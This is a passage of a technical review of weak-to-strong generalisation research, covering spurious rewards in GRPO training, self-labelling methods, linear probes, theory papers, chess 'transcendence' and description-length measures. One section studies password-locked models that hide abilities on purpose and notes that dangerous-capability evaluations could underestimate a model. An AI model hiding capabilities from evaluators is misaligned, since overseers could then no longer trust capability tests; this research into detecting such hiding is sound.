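| 13B, paths from the supervisor | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| 13B, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| 13B, expert demonstrations, then training to prefer them to its own attempts | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

Without a score for the untrained 13-billion-parameter model, we can't tell from these results whether prompting fails or how much of the student's score comes from learning the action syntax. An untrained score would be most useful if reported with the share of valid actions.

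The table shows that learning the syntax explains only part of the student's improvement. The student scored 4.6 to 6.0 points higher than the model trained on expert demonstrations, which also had ample opportunity to learn the syntax. The extra points probably reflect better choices of action. But the supervision was only partly weak, because the environment scored every attempt and the search used those scores to choose paths. The student's advantage may come more from the environment's accurate feedback than from the weak model.

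### Training with uninformative rewards

Experiments with reinforcement learning take random-label controls further. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An answer earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
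| it matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss says so | 21.4 |
| it contains a box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The figures that Chandak and colleagues audited differ slightly from these. A randomly labelled example in a prompt still shows the correct format, but a random reward doesn't, because an answer in any form can receive it. The reward for a boxed answer is therefore closer to the random-label control.

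The random reward can have an effect because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, limits its updates. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the tokens in answers with above-average rewards more likely and those in the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO maximises a clipped quantity for each token:

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

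Here A is positive for above-average rewards and negative for below-average ones, and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If ε = 0.2, rewards stop pushing the token's probability up once r passes 1.2, but penalties still push it down. Once r falls below 0.8, penalties stop pushing the probability down, but rewards still push it up. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can't reach an r of 1.2, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Only the lower limit can affect it, and that limit favors increases, while a rare token can reach both limits. Over many updates, this difference makes the model do more of what it already tended to do.

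When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, though some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is and supply no useful information about answers.

Reinforcing a model's existing behaviour helps only if that behaviour is useful. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (The paper also gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) After training with any of the flawed rewards, the model wrote code in around 90% or more of its answers. Llama and OLMo models, which had no such useful behaviour, mostly gained nothing from flawed rewards, and some got worse.

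A prompt can produce much of the gain that random rewards do. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt of placeholder text unrelated to mathematics improved the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt. If that means percentage points, the irrelevant text did nearly as well as the random rewards. These results support Chandak and colleagues' complaint that the untrained baseline was too low, and their view that reinforcement learning should at least beat a few-shot prompt, which needs no training.

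A gain from a format-only reward isn't necessarily due to format learning. Shao and colleagues rewarded a model for putting its answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right, but the gain came from a shift towards code. When they gave the reward only to answers without Python, it stopped helping. Rewards for correct answers still worked without Python. Rewards for wrong answers did too, perhaps because many of those answers were close to the right ones, though they helped less on harder tests.

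In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues put more weight on clipping and say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect genuine improvements in capability. Other researchers attribute the gains to memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to data contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the models' training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers, and traces these shortcuts to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and switching to a better method would also produce that change.

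The AIME results of Shao and colleagues offer some support for contamination. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are too recent for the model to have seen in pretraining, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year's set has 30 problems, so 10 points is only three problems, and the contrast is suggestive at most. Contamination is also unlikely to explain all the gains, because *Mirage or Method?* found gains on problems that had not leaked.

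## Eliciting knowledge the model already has

Fine-tuning on weak labels may help by bringing out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. A testable version of this idea is that the model had the information needed to judge individual cases before fine-tuning, and the labels only showed which information to use. For example, elicitation is enough for a model that can tell sound arithmetic from unsound but hasn't linked "True" to the arithmetic, while a model that can't tell them apart must be taught the difference.

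Scores alone don't distinguish eliciting knowledge the model already has from teaching it something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that both can start from the same zero-shot performance and improve with more data.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. This definition of possession is narrower than the definition above because it excludes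 knowledge that only fine-tuning can elicit.

Pointing to a concept takes little information. Suppose the labels could refer to any of 1,000 concepts that the model has. Singling out one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A correct yes/no label supplies at most one bit. If a label is right with probability p and the errors are random, it supplies at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 0.029 when p is 0.6. About 340 such labels would therefore be the bare minimum. The real number would be higher, but weak-label experiments often use thousands, so even very noisy labels could point to the right concept.

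This calculation fails for one competing concept, "what the supervisor would say". That concept fits all of the weak labels, while the truth fits only 60% of them. A student that chose a concept by fit alone would learn to imitate its supervisor. Elicitation therefore works only if the truth is more salient to the student or the supervisor is hard to imitate.

Burns and colleagues tested this by making the weak labels trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every question that gave the weak label as an opinion and asked what the model thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The student still had whatever knowledge of the tasks it started with, but training on the weak labels no longer elicited it.

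Students trained without the confidence loss are surprisingly bad at imitating their supervisors. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. In a few of the most successful runs with the confidence loss, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor.

### The argument and its disputed premise

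The usual argument for elicitation goes like this:

1. The student judges new cases more accurately than its supervisor.
2. The extra accuracy can't have come from the labels, because the labels contain the supervisor's mistakes.
3. So the knowledge was already in the student.

The first premise can be checked by measurement, and it holds in most of the OpenAI experiments. The second premise is disputed. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, they can average out over many examples, and the student may learn a rule that is more accurate than the labels.

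The conclusion also assumes that the student had no third source of information, but the text of the training examples could be one. In reward modelling, training on the text of chatbot replies raised PGR without any preference labels, and some of those replies may have come from stronger models.

Burns and colleagues give a separate reason to expect elicitation to work. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. That seems plausible and justifies looking for the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model has it. Better evidence comes from experiments designed so that the model does have the knowledge.

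### Labels the model writes itself

When a model labels its own training examples, the labels contain no outside information about individual cases. Any improvement must come from the model, the examples, or rules the researchers impose on the labels.

The simplest such method that Shrivastava and colleagues test makes the model's zero-shot answers logically consistent. On Alpaca, it compares the scores for two opposite claims. On GSM8K, the model scores several solutions to each problem. The method labels the highest-scoring solution "True", along with any other solution that reaches the same answer, and labels the rest "False". If no solution scores above zero, it labels them all "False".

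For example, suppose two solutions give the answer 50, with log-odds for "True" of +0.3 and −0.9, and a third gives 42, with log-odds of +0.1. Judged separately, they would be labeled "True", "False" and "True". The rule changes the labels to "True", "True" and "False".

Fine-tuning on these labels nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels on both Alpaca and GSM8K. So with about 2,000 examples, the models learned almost nothing from correct labels that they couldn't supply themselves. This is probably the most direct evidence for elicitation in the literature. The rule that two different answers can't both be right does add some outside information, but it doesn't indicate which answer is right, so it would be useless if the model's scores were random.

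Shrivastava and colleagues normally had the partly trained model label each new batch. When they instead trained on a fixed set of zero-shot labels made at the start, the results were significantly worse. The model evidently became a better judge as it trained, even without outside information about individual solutions.

The same method did not match correct labels on TruthfulQA, even though the consistency rule for that dataset leaks information about the correct answers. The rule gives two answers to a question the same label exactly when their correct labels are the same. Shrivastava and colleagues took it from Wen and colleagues so that they could compare results. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Ruling out London does not logically rule out the other three,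 but under this rule a model that is sure only that London is wrong must mark all four as false.

A stronger method came close on all three datasets. It puts the model's predictions from one round into the next round's prompt as labelled examples, and makes the predictions consistent each time. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. The leak makes the TruthfulQA results hard to interpret for both this method and Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

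The Alpaca results showed that the near-tie with correct labels disappears when training sets are much larger. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger runs probably teach the model something new, whereas smaller ones mostly elicit what it already knows. This fits the data, but some of the self-labelling runs also fell to near-chance performance, so part of the gap may just be due to unstable self-training.

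### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues also wanted a task on which models are much better than people, so they chose judging which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of the 48 pairs used as training examples.

The experiment put the labelled pairs in the prompt of Llama 3.1 70B, without fine-tuning. With labels from ICM, accuracy was about 80%, the same as with correct labels. Neither human labels nor zero-shot prompting of a commercial chat model elicited the ability. The annotators lacked the skill and the ICM labels came from the model itself, so the model must already have had the ability.

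The human labels failed, but labels that were right 70% of the time might have worked. The 48 used here were right only 53.8% of the time. If their errors were random, together they contain about 0.2 bits of information, too little to settle a single yes/no question. They were close to random labels, which also lowered accuracy on this task.

How much of the model's ability prompting missed depends on the zero-shot score, which is disputed. If it was about 65%, as Wen and colleagues found, better labels added another 15 points. If it was about 75%, as Shrivastava and colleagues found, the prompted model was already far better than the annotators, so this is hardly a case of failed prompting.

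Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the ICM labels, whose accuracy peaked at about 65% in their run and then gradually fell to about 60%. But when they put the model's own zero-shot answers in the prompt as examples, accuracy reached about 78%, matching a prompt with correct labels, so the model does have the ability.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all of these experiments, researchers have to infer that the model had the knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues instead built models with a hidden ability that they had put there themselves:

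1. They fine-tuned a capable model to do a task as well as possible.
2. They trained a fresh copy to imitate that model when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.
3. They fine-tuned this "password-locked" model without using the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Most of the locked models had seven billion parameters. The weaker model for the coding task, Pythia-1B, had one billion.

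When the training examples were good, few were needed. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single example often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution contains more information than a letter and is harder to memorise.

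The password-locked models give a rough idea of how many labels elicitation needs, but comparing them with natural cases can mislead. The two Qwen models that learned almost nothing from 500 chess puzzles were trained very briefly, whereas the password-locked models went over a few examples many times. For a fair comparison, the Qwen models would need many passes over the same 500 puzzles.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on weak examples, using answers from Llama-7B, many of which were wrong. The locked models then did better than Llama-7B but often much worse than they did with the password, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think the models probably outperformed Llama-7B because imitating it perfectly, errors included, was too hard for them.

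We know the model already had the ability here, so this is a real example of weak labels bringing out more than the supervisor could do. It also shows that a student that does poorly may be much more capable than its performance suggests. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that a test like that could underestimate what the model can do.

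Training the locked models on answers from the weak model they were imitating raised performance slightly on two of the four tasks. This is strange because the answers were examples of the bad performance the locked models already gave, so they can't have taught them anything useful. One possible explanation is that a weak model's answers still contain some correct steps, which the hidden ability predicts better than the imitation does. Training on those steps would then strengthen the hidden ability.

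A model fine-tuned on one area of mathematics also recovered its performance in the others. Training on examples from one task could unlock another, sometimes even when the tasks had different passwords. This is much easier to explain if training brings out an existing ability than if the model has to learn each skill from its own examples.

Rewards could replace examples if the locked model sometimes succeeded by chance. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explanations of mistakes, but it worked less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because the model produced too few correct solutions to reward. A failed attempt at elicitation therefore doesn't show that an ability is missing.

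Natural abilities may be harder to bring out than these, because the researchers had trained the model specifically to perform well, which probably made the hidden behaviour unusually salient. Fine-tuning may also hide an ability only superficially. To check this, they trained very small models on a toy task and locked some of them from the beginning of training. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as the others, but they did eventually unlock.

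### An image model that cannot be prompted

Prompting isn't always possible. DINO, the student in the image experiment, accepts no instructions. Burns and colleagues kept its weights fixed and used AlexNet's labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. AlexNet itself classifies 56.6% of the images correctly.

| DINO version | Supervisor | Probe on AlexNet's labels | Probe on correct labels | PGR |
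|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Because DINO's weights never changed, any information that distinguishes dog breeds was in its activations before AlexNet labelled any pictures. The probes on the two versions of DINO learned from the same labels, yet the one on ViT-B/8 scored 3.5 points higher. The difference presumably comes from what each version learned in pretraining, although the ViT-B/8 probe also made fewer passes through the data.

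This experiment fits the definition of elicitation only in part. DINO learned the visual distinctions in pretraining, but it had never seen a category label, so the probe had to learn the boundaries of 1,000 categories from the weak labels. It had 40,000 pictures, or about 40 per category, of which AlexNet labelled about 23 correctly. AlexNet's mistakes may also have averaged out across the pictures.

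### Linear probes before and after fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues also used linear probes to look for knowledge inside the language models. They trained each probe on the activations just before the output layer and averaged the results over some of the yes/no tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe on correct labels | 78% |
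| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the score to 78, closing 60% of the gap between the first probe (72) and full fine-tuning (82). Burns and colleagues interpret this as greater salience, meaning that the weak labels made the right concept easier to read from the model's activations, even though many of the labels were wrong.

Fine-tuning may also have added some of the computation that produces the extra six points, rather than only drawing out knowledge the model already had. A linear probe could not find the best answer in the original model, even with correct labels, and the extra points appeared only after fine-tuning.

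The original model may have known more than the 72% indicates, so that figure doesn't settle this. The information could have been in an earlier layer, or in the final one in a form that no linear probe can read. A useful control would be to fine-tune the model on random labels, or on a different task, before training the second probe. If accuracy still rose to 78%, the content of the weak labels would not explain the increase.

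The probe was trained on correct labels, so its 78% accuracy also doesn't show what someone with only weak labels could achieve. But it is noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student fine-tuned on weak labels alone, so the student's activations contained information that its answers didn't use.

### What the theory assumes

Two theory papers from May 2026 propose mathematical explanations of how weak labels bring out pretrained knowledge. Both have to assume something about what pretraining provides, and their results depend heavily on that assumption.

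Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represent a prompt and its reply as a list of d numbers, x, and define the true reward as a sum over K tasks:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k^\top x)$$

Each task depends on x only through one direction, θₖ. Pretraining is assumed to have narrowed this direction down to a subspace of s dimensions, where s is much smaller than d, without finding the direction itself. In three dimensions, this is like knowing that an arrow lies flat on a table without knowing which way it points.

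They prove that a small neural network trained on the weak model's outputs will then learn the direction. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^{3/2} and, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't depend on d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, the network needs about 1,000 examples, multiplied by factors the formula leaves out. Training the weak model takes far more examples in the same analysis.

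The largest of three quantities limits the student's accuracy: the error in the weak supervisor's outputs, the error in the direction the supervisor learned, and the share of training inputs that belong to other tasks. Because the limit includes the supervisor's own error in direction, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will beat its supervisor on the task. Under further conditions, it does guarantee that the student keeps what it knew about its other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning can make the same model forget tasks that resemble the new one.

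By the definition used here, this is only partly elicitation, although Awano and Suzuki call it that. The subspace comes from pretraining, but the student needs a direction within it to judge individual cases, and that direction comes from the labels.

The second paper, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), assumes that pretraining provides more. It considers a single task with one correct direction, v*, and models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close to v*, the student starts near the right answer. The method can't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so training first uses the weak labels to choose between the two. This step takes only one bit of information from the labels, because pretraining has already found the direction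 up to its sign.

A student that starts in a random direction makes essentially no progress in this model, even with correct labels, when the number of dimensions is very large and the number of examples grows in proportion. After a good start, its expected squared distance from v* is at most

$$c_T\,(2-2\tau) + (1-c_T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\varphi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

plus a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. Here τ measures how close to v* the student has to start, and c_T shrinks from 1 towards 0 over T training steps. The bound therefore moves from the first expression towards the second. In the second, δ is the step size, G measures the noise in each step, μ is the strength of the pull towards v*, and φ is the supervisor's bias. More training reduces the student's initial error but can't remove the part that comes from the bias.

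For three common choices of the network's response function, the proof requires fine-tuning to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v*, depending on the function. In simulations, starts up to about 50 degrees away also worked. The proof therefore assumes that pretraining has very nearly found the answer, and it shows how weak labels can make use of that knowledge. It does not establish whether real language models start this close. Neither theory compares fine-tuning with prompting, so neither explains why a model with such knowledge would fail zero-shot.

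Yao and colleagues also tested real models, using 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint to predict which replies were more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a one-billion-parameter model of the same family. The earliest checkpoints (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat the model that supplied their labels. Performance improved with later checkpoints and then levelled off.

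This is good evidence that pretraining matters, because the model's design stayed the same while the amount of pretraining changed. It is weaker evidence that the later versions had already learned the answers during pretraining, because better general features could also help a student learn a new rule from noisy labels.

They also found that the students did best when a linear probe trained on correct labels could already read the concept from the pretrained model. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. But each student was also a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so the comparison is between two linear classifiers that differ mainly in their labels. One would expect a strong correlation from that design whether the weak labels elicited knowledge or taught the final layer something new.

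## Learning something new from weak labels

A new capability is an ability that depends on information or computation the model gained during fine-tuning. Many unreliable labels together can contain the right answer even when no single label can be trusted, and a model can learn from them without having any of the answers beforehand.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose a model can tell mushroom species apart in photographs but has never learned which ones are edible. Half of the species are edible, so the model scores 50% zero-shot. Hurried annotators label 25 photographs of each species "edible" or "poisonous", and each label has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others.

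The model cannot connect a label to anything except the species, so all it can learn is how often the annotators called each species edible. If k of the 25 labels say "edible" and the model gives that answer a probability p, its training loss for the species is

$$-k\ln p - (25-k)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = k/25. With 18 "edible" labels, p is 0.72, so the model answers "edible" for every photograph of that species. It has learned the majority label, which is right with probability

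$$\sum_{j=13}^{25}\binom{25}{j}\,0.7^{\,j}\,0.3^{\,25-j}\approx 0.98$$

On new photographs of the same species, the student therefore scores 98%, while its annotators score 70%. The student would score about 84% with five labels per species, or with 25 per species that are right only 60% of the time.

The model learned which species were edible entirely from the weak labels, but by every measure used so far, the result looks like successful elicitation. It is a strict case because the prompted model scores below its supervisor, and the PGR is 0.94 if correct labels give 100%. The usual argument for elicitation assumes that a student's extra accuracy can't come from labels full of mistakes, but in this case all of the extra accuracy came from such labels.

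Pretraining still mattered because it let the student tell the species apart. Otherwise, it would have averaged the labels of different species. But the student could recognize a species without knowing whether it was edible, so it would still be guessing about any species with no labels.

### Mistakes that do not average out

The result depends on the mistakes being independent. If the annotators confuse some poisonous species with edible lookalikes in every photograph, the majority label for those species is wrong too. The table compares three sets of labels, each 70% correct overall.

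| Pattern of mistakes | Supervisor | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent on every photograph | 70% | 98% | 0.94 |
| Always wrong on a fifth of the species, 87.5% right on the others | 70% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Always wrong on 30% of the species, always right on the others | 70% | 70% | 0 |

In the last row, the student has learned to classify species exactly as its supervisor does, including the supervisor's systematic errors. A thousand photographs of each species would not correct those errors, because more labels reduce only the random part of the error.

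A weak supervisor model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so its mistakes aren't random like coin tosses. They can still average out if the student groups the cases differently. For instance, a small model might make mistakes on long sentences, while the student sorts the same cases by subject. If every subject has some long sentences, the mistakes will look random within each subject. Whether this happens in a real experiment depends on both models and can't be determined from the supervisor's accuracy alone.

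### Chess models that outplay their training data

The example assumes that the student gives the majority answer. A model that instead picks answers at random according to the probabilities it has learned would call the species above edible 72% of the time, and would be no more accurate than the annotators on average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. If k experts are equally likely to label each case, a model that perfectly imitates the mixture earns their average score, which can't exceed the best expert's:

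$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model can beat the best expert only if it is sampled at a low temperature, which concentrates its choices on the most probable answer. This amounts to a vote among the experts.

One test of this idea used chess. Small transformers with 50 million parameters learned to predict the next character in Lichess game records, using only games between players rated below a set limit. The models started from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of chess for the training to bring out. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

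At a temperature close to zero, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Their advantage over those players disappeared at higher temperatures. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay the players in its data at any setting.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

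Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one, whereas a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, they found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. But this comparison rests on three datasets and leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. Moves can also vary without being independent mistakes. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

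### Facts that pretraining could not contain

A second experiment, in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaced the names in a large network of facts with fictional ones so that a pretrained language model couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts. Each expert had the correct version of some facts and a corrupted version of the rest. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

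The student can learn the right answer here from labels that are wrong 80% of the time, because the wrong answers are scattered. About 20 of the 100 experts answer a question correctly. If the other 80 spread their answers over 50 alternatives, each alternative gets fewer than two votes on average. On a yes/no question, all 80 would give the same wrong answer, and the student would learn it. This kind of voting could also have helped the chess students whose labels were mostly wrong, but each puzzle had only one label, so any averaging must have been across similar positions.

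People often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested a case where voting isn't enough. Here each expert is reliable in some areas, and the researchers varied how far the experts kept to those areas when they wrote. For two experts, a and b, the condition for the model to beat both is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where r is how well an expert does on question x and g is the share of the training answers to x that come from that expert. In words, the expert who is better on a question also has to be the one who answers it more often. With enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model became highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small part of the whole. A practical consequence is that letting annotators skip cases they are unsure about may be worth more than collecting extra labels.

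### What the supervisor knows and the student does not

A weak supervisor may also have learned some things that the student hasn't. This is quite likely in the OpenAI design, because the supervisor has trained on correct labels that the student never sees.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for such knowledge in 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the OpenAI language tasks. The supervisors had one to three billion parameters and the students seven to nine billion. They first measured how similar the two models' mistakes were. The simplest version of their measure is

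$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the share of cases that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each 80% accurate would agree in this sense on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give each answer.

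Students gained more from weak labels on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but most of it came from differences in accuracy between the two models. With those differences held constant, it was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. Goel and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish cause, because nobody knows how to make two models less similar without also changing how capable they are.

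Their average accuracies are useful for another reason, since they include the student's score before training:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Cases that the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels gets right | 89.2% |

On average over 180 training runs, the untrained student scores lower than its supervisor, and fine-tuning on weak labels raises the student's score by 7.4 points. If the untrained student's score comes from an ordinary zero-shot prompt, this is a strict case of zero-shot prompting failing where fine-tuning on weak labels helps, although individual tasks may differ.

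To separate elicitation from transferred knowledge, the researchers then looked at the test cases where the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels disagreed. When the supervisor was wrong and that student was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, which they say can only be due to elicitation. When the reverse was true, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time, which they say can only be due to knowledge from the supervisor.

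Neither inference is safe. The mushroom student is also right on most of the cases its supervisor got wrong, without having known any of the answers, so averaging could produce some of the 71.9%. As for the 42.2%, a second run training the same model on correct labels, with a different random seed, would probably also be right on some of the cases the first run got wrong. Its accuracy on those cases would show how much of the 42.2% needs explaining.

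The supervisor's extra knowledge can't account for much of the total. The last row of the table is 2.9 points above the row before it, so the supervisor alone was right on about 2.9% of the test cases. The student got 42.2% of those right, which adds about 1.2 points to its accuracy. By the same arithmetic, the supervisor alone was wrong on about 10% of cases, and the student's correct answers there add about 7.2 points.

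The share may shrink further as models improve. Across 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A student model can learn less from a supervisor that makes mistakes on the same inputs.

### Larger training sets

When the training set grows from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training a model on its own labels falls behind training it on correct ones. With the larger set, correct labels raised scores on Alpaca and GSM8K by about ten points, while self-generated labels mostly didn't raise them. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that the larger runs probably taught the model something new.

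Some of the self-labelling runs also collapsed, so unstable training could explain part of the gap. Generating a single fixed set of labels at the start prevented the collapses, but two of the methods still did no better with the large training set than with the small one, so instability doesn't explain the missing gain for those two.

The inference seems right, though the experiment doesn't show what the model learned from the extra examples. On Alpaca it may have learned the labelers' preferences, and on GSM8K it may have learned to judge arithmetic better or to recognize the particular mistakes in that dataset's solutions. The comparison also used correct labels. With weak labels, the model should learn the same things more slowly if the labels' mistakes are independent, and would also learn the supervisor's errors if they are not.

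### A rule that only labels can reveal

The poem task of Wen and colleagues, where the "better" poem is the one that mentions the sun, is an extreme case of a gap that self-labelling can't close. Their method, ICM, looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. Once enough labels were in place, those based on the word "sun" would do well on that test, but so would labels based on the word "moon", on rhyme, on ordinary poetic quality, or on preferring the poem without the sun. The intended rule can't be determined from the poems alone, so the information has to come from external labels or a better prompt.

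But the model would use these labels only to learn which question to answer, so even proving that a model needed outside labels doesn't show that it learned to judge cases better.

Picking one rule out of 1,000 also takes far less information than learning which of 1,000 mushroom species are edible. Picking the rule takes 10 bits, which requires at least 84 labels that are right 70% of the time. Learning the edible species takes 1,000 bits, one for each species, and therefore at least 8,400 such labels.

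### Measuring the difference

If ten bits count as elicitation and a thousand as teaching, the distinction is largely a matter of degree, and where to draw the line is a judgment call. But the amount of information can still be measured, and it may fall into two fairly distinct ranges.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes such a measure. Before the model trains on each label, the researcher records how many bits it would take to encode that label using the model's current predictions. A label to which the model gives a probability of ½ costs one bit, and one it is sure of costs almost nothing. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost minus what the same number of new labels would cost after training:

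$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Two models could both start with a loss of one bit per label and end at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. If the first drops to 0.1 after ten examples, its EDL is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 − 100 = 9 bits. If the second improves steadily throughout, its average loss is 0.55 bits and its EDL is 550 − 100 = 450 bits. The second model absorbed fifty times as much information, even though the two models' scores before and after training are identical.

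In this framework, elicitation has a small EDL, and the EDL per example falls as the training set grows because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. With teaching, the EDL per example can rise at first, since a model may have to learn many separate facts before it does well on new cases. For example, if examples of the 1,000 species arrive in random order, it takes about 7,500 on average to include every species at least once. Learning an answer format also causes an early bump in the EDL per example, so the paper recommends scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

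The best evidence that eliciting a skill differs from teaching one comes from changing what the model knows beforehand. The paper previews an experiment in which researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator. Learning the target task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Randomly permuting the labels brought the EDL close to zero. *Bits That Count* (2026) similarly reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension and science questions.

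A yes/no label contains at most one bit, so on average it can't give more than one bit of information about the underlying rule. The framework's claim that it can give far more is true only of individual surprising labels. If only one rule in 1,000 predicts "True" for some case, seeing "True" identifies that rule and gives about ten bits. But this happens once in 1,000 times, so the label gives about 0.01 bits on average. A single long answer can contain hundreds of bits, which better explains how one example can sometimes unlock an ability.

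Weak labels raise a further problem because EDL compares training labels with test labels from the same source. If both come from the weak supervisor, a student that learns all of the supervisor's systematic errors has a high EDL. EDL measures how much the student learned from the labels, so a separate check is needed to find out how much of that is correct.

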